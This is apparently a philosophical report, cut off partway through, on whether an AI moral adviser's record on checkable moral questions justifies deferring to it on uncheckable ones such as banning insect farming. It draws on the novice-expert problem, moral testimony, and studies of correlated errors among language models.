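# Can an AI's track record on moral questions we can check justify deferring to it on those we cannot?

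## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that gives moral advice can earn a track record if people ask it questions whose answers they can work out for themselves and count how often it is right. Eventually, someone will ask it a moral question whose answer nobody can work out. Whether the record is a reason to defer to its answer is a problem in social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how people learn from one another. The problem also draws on ethics and on experiments with AI systems.

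Suppose a government asks an AI adviser whether to ban insect farming. Officials have tested the adviser on 200 moral questions that they could check, and it got 190 right. The adviser answers that the insects' suffering justifies a ban, but nobody can check that answer.

The government and its test are imaginary, but real governments face similar decisions. Farms raise trillions of insects for food and animal feed, chiefly black soldier flies, yellow mealworms and crickets (Barrett (2024), in *New frontiers in animal welfare science*). In 2025 the British government consulted on letting farmers feed insects to pigs and chickens, a change that campaigners opposed in *Why it’s important to fill out this consultation*. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and their relatives, but not insects. In January 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee called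 for a clear process to review new evidence of sentience, in *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*. In November, 126 academics and professionals repeated the call in an open letter, which one of them reproduces (Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*). The European Union's directive on farm animals also excludes insects, according to *Identification of Legal Barriers to the Rearing and Processing of Insects* (2026), though Dutch law requires keepers to spare insects hunger, pain and stress.

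### The argument in steps

The case for following the adviser is short:

1. The adviser is reliable on moral claims that people can check.
2. Reliability on checkable moral claims is evidence of reliability on uncheckable ones.
3. One should defer to an adviser whom one has good reason to think reliable on the question at hand.
4. So the government should defer to the adviser on the ban.

The 95 per cent score in premise 1 (190 out of 200) relies on people to choose the questions and know the answers. The next three sections test this premise: how a layperson can judge an expert at all, which moral claims people can check, and how to score an AI's answers to them. The argument depends most on premise 2, which the following three sections test as a statistical inference, through arguments about what moral competence consists in, and against experiments on AI systems. The report then tests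 premise 3 by considering what people lose by deferring even to a reliable adviser and how much weight its advice should get.

The third premise does not follow from the second, because evidence of reliability can fall well short of a good reason to rely. A careful car driver is more likely than a random adult to handle a lorry well, but no haulage firm would let them drive one on that basis. Even if the 190 right answers are some evidence that the adviser is reliable on the insect question, the government needs to know roughly how strong that evidence is and what it stands to lose if the adviser is wrong.

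Philosophers considered a version of this argument before there were AI systems to apply it to. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers any moral question on request. Most people feel that something is wrong with using it. One explanation is that nobody could establish the app's reliability, because checking a moral expert's past answers requires recognising the moral truth oneself, and anyone who can do that doesn't need the expert. Howell replies that a person might judge well within a certain range of values, use that ability to establish someone else's track record, and then defer to them on a matter outside the range. This is exactly the government's reasoning, but Howell offers it only as a possibility and doesn't ask when skill inside the range carries over to questions outside it.

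### Deference, testimony and understanding

To *defer* is to believe or do something because an adviser says so, without relying on one's own grasp of the reasons. Whether someone has deferred depends on what sustains the belief afterwards, and Howell points out that advice can prompt a belief without sustaining it. If a minister reads the adviser's case for a ban, finds it sound and could now defend it herself, she has taken advice but not deferred. Howell defines deference in terms of relying on another's act of *believing*, which for an AI would raise the question of whether it believes anything. The definition above refers to what the adviser says, so it leaves that question open.

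Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) draw the same distinction in *Rage against the authority machines*, a paper on how to design AI moral advisers. In their example, a man notices that it has started to rain. He can tell his friend, who takes his word for it, or he can point at the window so that she turns and sees the rain herself. They call the second way of learning "inspiration", and it works only as far as the learner's own abilities reach. Deference, the first way, can take her beyond those abilities, and it is how anybody today knows who the last emperor of Byzantium was. Pointing out the adviser's reasons would be enough if the minister could judge them for herself, so the hard case is the one where she can't.

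A moral claim is *checkable* for a person if she can establish whether it is correct without relying on her adviser, and *uncheckable* for her if she cannot. Nearly everyone can check the claim that it is wrong to keep a tenant's deposit out of spite. An uncheckable claim can become checkable, as when the minister comes to see for herself why a ban is right. An adviser's *track record* consists of its scored answers to checkable claims. *Transfer* means that an adviser that is reliable on checkable claims is also reliable on uncheckable ones, and premise 2 assumes transfer.

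*Moral testimony* is someone's statement that something is right, wrong, good or bad, when the hearer takes the statement as a ground for believing it. If it comes without reasons, as in the bare remark that eating animals is wrong, it is pure moral testimony in the vocabulary of Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*. Hills contrasts what a hearer gets from such a remark with *moral understanding*, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong, and spells that grasp out as a set of abilities. Let *p* be the claim that farming mealworms is wrong, and let *q* be the reason that makes it so. Someone who understands why *p* can

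- follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
- explain it in her own words;
- draw the conclusion *p*, or probably *p*, from *q*;
- give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*;
- make both of those last two moves for a similar but different pair, *p′* and *q′*, about shrimps, say.

Understanding why *p*, like knowing that *p*, requires *p* to be true. Someone can come to know *p* by being told it, but the abilities that understanding requires take practice, as swimming does. A minister who defers may therefore end up with a true belief about mealworms and no idea what to think about shrimps. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters, and McGrath's *Skepticism about pure moral deference* extends the dispute to cases with artificial moral advisers.

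### Facts and morals in the same claim

"Insect suffering is reason enough for a ban" mixes a moral judgement with a good deal of biology and economics, and the biology is unsettled. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) assessed six orders of insects against eight criteria for sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain. Adults of two orders, one that includes flies and one that includes cockroaches, met six criteria with high confidence. Crabs and lobsters had met five, and British law recognises them as sentient. But Barrett, who took part in the insect review, warns against ranking the orders by their scores, because there was no research on many of the criteria. *Six-legged suffering* (Ireland, 2025) sets out the case on the other side. The psychologist Shelley Adamo found little evidence that insect brains have the kind of coordinated network that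 produces pain in humans, and no study has conclusively shown injured insects choosing a painkiller for their injuries.

More experiments might settle much of this, but a moral question would remain. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) gives the everyday example of a couple wondering whether to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They may know that the parents would be glad to pay and still be unsure whether it is reasonable to ask. With insects, the remaining question is roughly whether a realistic chance that farmed insects suffer, multiplied over trillions of animals, outweighs cheaper feed and the livelihoods of the farmers. No measurement of a fly's brain will answer that. Even proof that insects feel nothing would not settle the matter for everyone. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* (2026)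 notes that some ethical traditions, including Jainism, extend concern to living things whether or not they can suffer.

A moral claim is mixed if its truth depends on facts still in dispute, and purely moral if it does not. The difference affects what a track record can show, because an adviser might earn most of its 190 right answers by combining extensive knowledge of medicine, law and biology with moral assumptions that nobody contests. That record would be good, but it would provide little evidence about how the adviser weighs a trillion flies against the price of chicken.

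It also affects what the government does with the adviser's answer. In *Moral Testimony*, Fletcher (2016) describes someone who already believes that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain. An expert on animal pain then tells him that eating fish is wrong. He can treat the verdict as evidence that fish do feel pain, and then draw the moral conclusion himself. Fletcher calls this indirect reliance and finds nothing troubling in it. A minister could use the adviser's answer in the same way, provided she already had a view about what follows if insects suffer.

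Howell sorts such cases by what the adviser contributes. In *empirical* moral deference, the adviser supplies only the facts. In *derivative* deference, it works out what the minister's own values imply, as a priest might for a believer torn between honesty and honouring her parents. In *foundational* deference, the minister takes on a value she did not have before, for instance that very faint suffering counts in proportion to the number of creatures that feel it. Howell finds each kind more problematic than the one before. The adviser's answer on the ban could require any of the three, and a bare "yes, ban it" would not reveal which.

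It is also possible to defer in action without deferring in belief. Howell gives the example of a husband who wears whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming an opinion about whether it looks best. Similarly, a government can ban insect farms, or halt new ones for five years, because of the adviser's answer while every minister remains undecided about insects. Howell worries mainly about belief, but the government's actions are what affect the farms. Whether to act depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the adviser is to be right, so it could be reasonable to pause a new industry on advice that nobody in the cabinet is prepared to believe.

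### What makes a moral answer right

Saying that the adviser got 190 answers right assumes that moral questions have right answers. According to moral realism, some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, and an answer is right when it fits those facts. On another view, the right answer is the one we would accept after full reflection, with the relevant information in hand and our inconsistencies sorted out. The government's problem arises on both views. If moral facts are independent of us, some advisers may be better placed than others to find them, and McGrath, quoted by Fletcher, observes that a realist should expect there to be moral experts. If right answers depend on reflection, nobody has finished reflecting about insects, so the adviser's answer is in effect a forecast of where that reflection would end. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets out to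 show that deference is puzzling on various non-realist views as well as on realism.

If moral questions have no right answers, the record shows that the adviser agreed 190 times with verdicts the officials stand by. The question is then whether that agreement gives them a reason to adopt its verdict on insects as well. It might. Sliwa cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who holds that moral judgements express the norms a person accepts. But he also holds that, in the right conditions, the fact that someone else finds a norm credible counts in favour of accepting it.

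### How a language model is trained

The adviser in the example is a language model, a program that produces text. It learns how to respond through training rather than following rules that someone wrote out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such a model consists of layers of connected processing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. They then have it answer questions, collect ratings of the answers from people or other models, and adjust the weights again to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

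Both stages affect what we can infer from 190 right answers. People have written a great deal about familiar moral questions, and a model trained on all of it can learn what they usually say. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted how humans answer questions would not thereby show mathematical competence. But a model may be unable to predict so much moral argument without learning something about how the argument works. The ratings raise a different problem, because raters can reward a correct answer only where they can recognise one. On a question like the insect ban, they can reward only what they find convincing.

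## Judging an expert when you are not one

The officials want to know whether their adviser is any good on moral questions, but they are not moral experts themselves. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anybody could tell a real doctor from a pretender. An examiner could question the man about health and disease and watch how he treats people, but an examiner who doesn't know medicine couldn't judge whether the answers were true or the treatments correct. Socrates concludes that only another doctor could expose a quack, and that any expert "will only know his fellow in art or wisdom, and no one else".

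Philosophers now call this the *novice-expert problem*. John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is inevitably blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that it need not be, and much of the later debate starts from his paper. He mostly discusses a novice choosing between two experts who contradict each other, such as a juror listening to rival witnesses. The government has only one adviser, but it could easily consult another, and evidence that helps a novice choose between two experts also helps her decide whether to trust one.

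Some philosophers think that people are entitled to believe what they are told unless they have a reason not to. That doesn't help the juror, who can't believe both witnesses. The entitlement is also easy to lose. In one of Goldman's examples, a driver rests in a parked car with her eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. She has no reason to doubt him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is blindfolded. A novice similarly needs to find out whether an expert is in a position to know what he claims, but can't tell just by looking.

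### What makes someone an expert

Goldman defines an expert in a subject as someone who has an extensive stock of true beliefs about it and the skills to apply them successfully to new questions. Reputation does not make someone an expert, and neither does knowing slightly more than a badly misinformed public. An adviser that had only memorised the answers to the officials' 200 questions would not qualify, because an expert must also be able to answer new ones. An expert on tenants' deposits, for example, must be able to handle a deposit dispute that nobody has seen before. The definition does not specify whether questions about insects belong to the same subject, so it leaves open whether she must be able to handle those too.

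Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert". In this sense, someone who is wrong about a field's main questions can still be an expert if they thoroughly know the state of the debate, such as what evidence exists and how leading researchers have reacted to it. A language model could easily be that kind of expert on ethics. It might give an excellent account of what philosophers have written about insects and still be wrong about whether to ban insect farms.

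The definition mentions beliefs, and it is unclear whether an AI has any. In later work Goldman put more emphasis on an expert's ability to help other people solve problems they couldn't solve alone, and he suggested that even Google might count as an expert of sorts. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) contrasts theories that require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons with functional theories, which require only that it be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. A functional authority is enough for the government's purposes. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, likewise argue that comparing AI to human experts need not show that AI is an expert, only that it can be a source of authority and trust.

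Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice can't check it and *exoteric* if she can. Technical vocabulary can make a statement esoteric, but a statement can also be esoteric to someone who understands every word. An example is "Farming mealworms is wrong", which is so simply worded that people can easily overestimate their ability to judge it.

He then lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who know the field, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

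### The adviser's arguments

A novice can use an expert's argument directly, by judging whether its premises are true and support its conclusion. A minister who can do that doesn't need to defer. One who can't may still use the argument indirectly, by inferring expertise from how the debate goes. Suppose one expert answers every point a rival raises, and the rival never answers the expert's points. The minister can't tell whether the answers are sound, but superior expertise would explain the pattern, and a superior expert is more likely to be right. Goldman accepts this as evidence, though far from conclusive. He puts less weight on quick, smooth answers, because a witness can be coached to give them.

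Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks the indirect method fails exactly when people need it. In a serious public dispute both sides have skilled speakers, and a debater who is well prepared will outperform a genuine expert who is not. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, argues that winning a debate may even be a bad sign. A flat-Earther can prepare plausible replies to the few well-known proofs that the Earth is round, but a scientist can't prepare for every bad argument because the flat-Earther can always invent more.

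Language models add to the problem because, as Harris notes, a fake expert can use one to produce credible-looking arguments. When the adviser is itself a model, raters have also rewarded it during training for answers they found convincing. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how a novice might judge an AI's answer about a medical condition by its tone or length. A clinician would check whether the answer gets the urgency right and whether its confidence matches the evidence. The officials can at least test their adviser by asking for the best case *against* a ban. If that case is just as impressive, they can't use the adviser's eloquence to tell which side is right.

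The philosopher David Matheson suggested that novices judge experts by their intellectual character, trusting those who take opposing views seriously and admit their mistakes. Harris replies that good intellectual practice often looks bad to laypeople, who may see it as arrogant or closed-minded. Evolutionary biologists refuse to debate creationists, and scientists dismiss some ideas without a hearing. They also take one another's results on trust, because a scientist who insisted on redoing everyone else's work would make little progress. Promoters of conspiracy theories, by contrast, challenge their critics to debates and urge their audience to think for themselves.

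Experts can't easily solve this by behaving in ways laypeople admire. Harris argues that if doctors had debated and tested every alternative treatment proposed during the COVID-19 pandemic, they would mostly have wasted their time, and some would have ended up with false beliefs. He concludes that laypeople need a better idea of what intellectual virtue looks like, or should rely more on scientific institutions than on the apparent character of individual scientists. Laypeople have a further reason to be cautious with an AI adviser, because a developer can train a model to list objections and admit uncertainty, and those habits will make it sound trustworthy whether or not its moral judgement is good.

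### Agreement among advisers

Officials who worry that one adviser might be wrong can ask several. Suppose they think a ban is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each of three advisers gets questions like this right 80 per cent of the time, whether a ban is right or wrong. An adviser is then four times as likely to recommend a ban if it is right (80 per cent) as if it is wrong (20 per cent). One recommendation raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If the advisers are independent, each further recommendation multiplies the odds by four. Three recommendations give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent.

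Now suppose the three advisers are copies of one program that always gives the same answer. If the first recommends a ban, the other two are certain to do the same, whether or not a ban is right. Their agreement therefore adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

Goldman illustrates the general point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. A second adviser adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the chance of agreement is 40 per cent in both cases, the second opinion adds nothing, even though the two advisers often differ. The second adviser must have some chance of catching the first one's mistakes, which it could do by reaching its view independently or by critically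 examining the first adviser's reasons.

Advisers can also fall between copies and full independence. For example, three advisers who are each right 80% of the time might share a single answer on a random half of all questions and answer the other half independently. The chance that all three recommend a ban is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.656 if a ban is right, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104 if it is wrong. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 6.3 to 1.

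| Relation between the three advisers | Odds after all three recommend a ban | Probability that a ban is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 to 1 | about 98% |
| Same answer on half of questions, independent on the rest | about 6.3 to 1 | about 86% |
| Copies | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Sharing answers only half the time therefore destroys most of the benefit of asking three advisers.

Existing AI models make many of the same mistakes, at least on the non-moral questions researchers have tested. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (1 would be perfect correlation), compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested smaller models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between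 different models. With that much correlation, 30 estimates are worth about as much as 1.65 independent ones.

Voting doesn't solve the problem. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but counting votes couldn't reveal which model that was.

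Using AI advisers from rival companies may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge other models' output, judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, so better models could make the problem worse. Overlapping training text is a likely cause, although misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. If the training text neglects or sentimentalises insects, three models could recommend the same policy for the same bad reason.

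Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that opinions can sometimes add evidence even when they are not independent, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. A follower's opinion might add evidence if she chose her guru carefully from among many, because her choice is some evidence that he is worth following. Copies of a program make no such choice, so this argument is little help to the government.

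Levy points out that real experts routinely depend on one another, as when a biologist takes evolutionary theory partly on trust, and that it takes knowledge of the field to tell when this dependence has gone too far. Climate contrarians exploit this difficulty by dismissing the scientific consensus as groupthink. The officials are better off than a layperson facing two camps of scientists, because they can put the same checkable questions to several models and count how often the models make the same mistake. But then they are using track records to decide how much weight to give the models' agreement.

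### Appraisal by other experts

Novices often rely on people who know a field to tell them who is good at it. Goldman counts degrees and professional licences as appraisals of this kind, since a university awards a degree to someone its own experts have approved. He regards such appraisals as another form of agreement among experts, with the same weakness. If the examiners are wrong, the people they certify are likely to be wrong in the same way. He cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which argued that their members had impressive credentials but very doubtful expertise.

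The novice also has to decide which appraisers to trust, which is the same problem as deciding which experts to trust. Levy points out that in long-running disputes both sides have people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with those casting doubt on climate science. The doubters also set up their own institutions and awarded their own prizes.

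An AI adviser has no degree, but experts can write an exam for it and mark its answers. Such an exam would be informative in medicine or law. In ethics, the officials would first have to choose the examiners, and Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024), in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, note that people have treated priests, philosophers, elders and gurus as moral experts. Using a second AI to mark the first would not avoid this choice, because the second AI would also have learned its standards from somewhere. It might well share the first one's errors.

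### Interests and biases

An expert who gains from a conclusion deserves less trust when she reaches it. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, but the gap is wide enough to make a reader wary. This kind of evidence is useful to novices because they can often find out who paid for a study even when they can't evaluate the research.

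Laypeople may find it hard to tell how payment has affected an expert's judgement. Climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants and prestige, and Levy concedes that scientists respond to such incentives. He thinks the accusation does not accurately describe climate science, but that a layperson who is seriously unsure whom to trust would struggle to see why.

An AI adviser isn't paid, but the company that built it may have customers in farming or hope to win more government contracts. The officials can look into those interests. They would find it much harder to discover whether the preferences of the people who rated the model's answers have biased its views on insects.

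Goldman is more worried about biases that affect a whole field, because everyone the novice might consult is likely to share them. Such a bias can arise when certain points of view are missing. Writing about insects is an extreme case, since people wrote all of it and many of them regard insects as pests. Every model that learned from this writing could lean the same way, and then comparing models wouldn't expose the bias. The officials, who grew up with the same attitudes, might not notice it either.

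### Track record

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. But they seem to face Plato's difficulty, which also came up with Howell's moral app: a novice who could check the expert's answers wouldn't need the expert.

Goldman's solution is that a statement is esoteric only relative to a time and a position. In 2000, when Goldman was writing, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. On the day itself, anyone standing in a street in Santa Fe will be able to see whether there is one. An astronomer whose predictions of this kind repeatedly turn out to be right must have some way of knowing that others lack. A novice can draw that conclusion without learning any astronomy.

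A car owner may not know what is wrong with her engine, but she can see whether it starts after the mechanic replaces a part. Success is stronger evidence of skill when there were many ways to fail. A doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a sequence of steps that worked among countless sequences that didn't. A lucky guess is much more likely when the question is whether to ban something, because there are only two answers, so it takes a long run of correct answers to rule out luck.

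Track records also make the other kinds of evidence more useful. Goldman argues that once novices have used track records to identify a few experts, they can reasonably trust those experts' students and the colleagues they recommend. Agreement is then stronger evidence too, because the novice has some reason to think that the people who agree are reliable, whereas without any track record she could check opinions only against other opinions.

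An AI adviser's track record can be easier to check than a human expert's. Goldman admits that a juror can't collect the past results of two rival witnesses, but officials can put thousands of questions to a model before they rely on it. They should repeat the test when the developer releases a new version, since it may be less reliable than the old one.

But track records are more valuable in some fields than in others. Weather forecasters can prove themselves in a few weeks, as Harris observes, while historians make few predictions and climate scientists make complicated ones about the distant future. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that an expert's intuition is valid where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A moral adviser may have had plenty of feedback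 about what people approve of, which is not the same as feedback about what is right.

A real success can also be evidence of a different ability from the one we need to judge. In Levy's example, a mechanic fits new brake pads that work well. This is evidence that he can fit brake pads, but the customer still doesn't know whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, the insect adviser might have shown that it can apply familiar moral rules to tenants and landlords, but the government needs to know whether it can tell which creatures the rules should protect.

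Sometimes experts can't even agree on what happened. Levy mentions the dispute over COVID-19 lockdowns, which prevented deaths from the disease but also did economic and psychological harm. Judging that harm depends partly on how recessions affect mortality. One estimate links the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another links it to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths. But other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If specialists can't settle such a question about the past, a novice can't use it to score anyone's predictions. Levy adds that where track records are clear, people have usually consulted them already and the dispute is over. That is less true of AI advisers, because they are new and a government can test them itself.

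His more general conclusion, which is harder to avoid, is that all five kinds of evidence help people extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, but can't create justified trust from nothing. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions will end up with the wrong experts even after checking credentials and track records conscientiously. In the government's case, the trusted source is the officials' own judgement about the 200 test questions. If that judgement were poor, the adviser could score 95 per cent by sharing the officials' mistakes, because they would mark those answers right.

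The eclipse avoids this problem because whether it happens doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the astronomer. This independence is the main reason track record looks stronger than the other four kinds of evidence, which all leave the novice relying on how an expert comes across, what other people think, or guesses about motives. A record is only that strong if there is what the thesis calls an independent check, a way to tell whether an answer is right without using the judgement being tested.

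The adviser must also answer before it could have learned the result, because otherwise a correct answer doesn't show that it can predict. This is a practical problem with language models, which are trained on so much text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, models made near-certain predictions on some questions, which suggests that the outcomes had leaked into their training data.

Moral questions may not allow such a test. Bina and colleagues observe that track records and the other usual signs of expertise work badly in ethics because people disagree about what counts as success. A government that bans insect farming can later count the farms that closed and check the price of chicken feed, but it is far from obvious that anyone will ever be able to verify that the ban was right.

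## Deciding which moral claims can be checked

The officials decided for themselves which of the adviser's 200 answers were right. Some philosophers think this makes the score worthless, because nobody can check a moral claim in the way a track record requires.

McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, asks why people are uneasy about deferring to moral experts if there are moral facts for the experts to know. One possible explanation is that moral experts exist but nobody can tell who they are. In *Sarah McGrath*, an interview on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she contrasts ethics with fields where people can check the results. Anyone can check an app's forecast of rain by going outside, much as they can check the eclipse prediction in Goldman's example, and customers can judge a cobbler by whether the shoes last. But when Peter Singer,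 a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, give different answers to a moral question, we can't look anywhere to see who is right. We have to use our own moral judgement, which McGrath says is "not really an independent check".

The argument runs as follows:

1. A track record can identify an expert only if someone can tell which answers were right without using the kind of judgement that is under test.
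2. The only way to tell whether a moral answer is right is to use moral judgement.
3. So no track record can identify a moral expert.

The officials disagreed with the adviser on 10 of the 200 questions, so the number it got right can differ from the number they got right by at most 10. If the officials were right about 180 questions, the adviser was right about between 170 and 190. If they were right about only 140, it was right about between 130 and 150. Its score is 190 in both cases, because the score measures how often the adviser agrees with the officials. The officials need some other reason to think that their own answers were mostly right.

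McGrath herself stops short of step 3. She thinks ethics differs from forecasting in degree, because we do get some evidence about who is reliable, though it is harder to interpret than the weather we check forecasts against. For example, she thinks that if moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might fairly easily identify the experts.

### Needing an adviser and being able to check one

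Howell's app illustrates a difficulty, which is that anyone who can check a moral expert doesn't need one. In 2007 Michael Cholbi drew a more pessimistic conclusion from this difficulty, which he calls the *credentials problem*. He accepts that moral experts may exist and can recognise one another, but argues that non-experts can't get round the problem by examining an adviser's reasons, because telling good reasons from bad takes the same knowledge as telling good advice from bad.

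Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, replies that this is a problem only for someone with no moral competence at all, and that hardly anyone who asks for moral advice is like that. In one of Nguyen's examples, a teacher has to decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism. The teacher's friend Samantha thinks the student should get another chance. Over the years, she and the teacher have almost always ended up agreeing, but she takes moments to reach a conclusion that takes the teacher a month. The teacher was able to check her earlier judgements but still needs her now, because this decision can't wait a month.

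Cholbi's later work suggests how he might answer. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), he discusses the saying that a lawyer who represents himself has a fool for a client. He argues that a lawyer who is too close to her own case is in effect a non-expert who defers to an expert. He could say the same about the teacher. But the lawyer has still watched her colleagues handle other people's cases, and she can use what she knows about them to choose one.

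Nguyen thinks McGrath's problem is harder to solve than Cholbi's. Cholbi asks whether one person can find a moral expert for her own use. McGrath wants a test that everybody would accept, and in a passage Nguyen quotes, she observes that for moral vision there is "no analogue to an eye exam". People with very different moral outlooks will grade the same adviser differently, so they can't settle on a common credential while they disagree. This may not bother a private citizen, but a government that bans insect farming on an adviser's word has to justify the ban to insect farmers, who may reject the moral answers it used to grade the adviser.

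In 2012, Martin Hoffmann took the criteria that philosophers had developed for identifying experts in the empirical sciences, such as Goldman's, and applied them to morality. He found that none were suitable. He argued that this doesn't conflict with the reliance of many ethics committees on moral experts, because such experts have other useful tasks to perform.

Criteria written specifically for ethics are not much better. Singer's criteria for moral expertise are reasoning logically, understanding moral concepts, knowing the main ethical theories, having the relevant facts and having time to think. A good language model would probably meet all five. McGrath objects that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who meet all the criteria constantly contradict one another.

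### Holding your own judgement to the same standard

Sliwa rejects the demand for an independent check as too strong, since nobody has an independent check on her own moral judgement either. If the lack of one were a reason for the officials not to trust an adviser, it would also be a reason not to trust themselves, and thinking the matter through alone would be no safer than asking. Memory is similar, since checking one memory means relying on other memories.

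Sliwa's reply is a good answer to someone who thinks that moral judgement can never be trusted, but it is less helpful in deciding whether to trust a particular AI. The officials can easily do without the AI, whereas they can hardly avoid relying on their own moral sense. The reply allows them to start from their own judgement when they mark the AI's answers, but they still have to worry about how good that judgement is.

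Nguyen describes how a racist who uses his own moral judgement to pick advisers will pick other racists, who will confirm his views and make him more confident in them. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber". Its members need not be lazy or dishonest, like the people Levy describes who start out trusting the wrong institutions. In medicine or engineering, a patient's death or a bridge's collapse would interrupt this process. If morality has no such outside test, choosing advisers can improve the judgement of people who start with decent judgement but can only worsen it for those who start with terrible judgement.

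### Feedback from people who took the advice

In 2021 Amber Riaz proposed an outside test. She suggests looking at what happens to people who follow an adviser's advice:

1. Someone starts acting on the advice, and nothing else of importance changes in her life during that period.
2. Her life changes for better or worse, in ways that people who know her can see.
3. Given what everyone knows about how people's lives go, and some details of her situation, the changes suggest that the advice was right or wrong.
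4. The adviser turns out to be right in a high proportion of such cases.
5. The best explanation is that the adviser has moral knowledge.

Suppose a man asks whether he should stop hiding his debts from his wife. The adviser says yes, the man tells her, and a year later the couple quarrel less and trust each other more. A neighbour can see that the advice was good, even if she wouldn't have known what to tell him. Riaz acknowledges that Step 3 takes some moral judgement, but she argues that this judgement is too elementary to make the expert unnecessary. She also points out that philosophers who deny that an independent check exists tend to consider only hard cases, without explaining why easier ones shouldn't count.

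Riaz sets her examples in a traditional community whose members know a lot about one another. The officials assessing an AI adviser would not know most of its users, so they would need to follow up a large sample of them. They would also need a comparison group, because people who follow advice to confess their debts may already have stronger marriages than those who ignore it, in which case step 1 fails. A trial that randomly assigned people to get the adviser's help could address this.

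Step 5 is less certain. An adviser might know what makes couples happy without having any moral insight. Riaz replies that advice about what to do must draw on some knowledge of values as well as descriptive facts. But that knowledge could be no more than the assumption that a happy marriage is better than an unhappy one.

The feedback can also favour the wrong advice. Imagine a nurse who discovers that a surgeon is falsifying records. She ought to report him, but colleagues will shun her and she may lose her job. Suppose 20 per cent of nurses who report are better off for it, compared with 60 per cent of those who stay silent. An adviser who recommends silence would then have three times as many satisfied clients as one who gives the right advice. Such cases are not unusual, since Riaz accepts that what is morally good often differs from what is good for the person who does it.

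An assessor could fix the example by also counting the effects on patients. She would again reach the right verdict, because it is easy to see that patients' safety outweighs the nurse's career. If she had to weigh serious harm to the nurse against a slight chance of a small benefit to very many patients, she would need exactly the kind of judgement that people consult a moral expert for. We can therefore use feedback to learn a good deal about how an adviser handles marriages and friendships, where it is hard to predict what will happen but fairly easy to recognise a good result.

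### Six ways to check a moral claim

People can check some moral claims, though none as clearly as a weather forecast. An official who adds a question to the test should be able to say how she knows the answer. There are six main ways she might know it, and if none applies, she should leave the question out.

Many answers rest on near-universal agreement. One is that it is wrong to break a promise just because keeping it has become inconvenient. Cholbi thinks nearly everyone knows that deceiving or injuring others needs a justification, so he requires a moral expert to know significantly more than this. An adviser probably has to get such questions right to be usable, and doing so shows that it has learned common morality.

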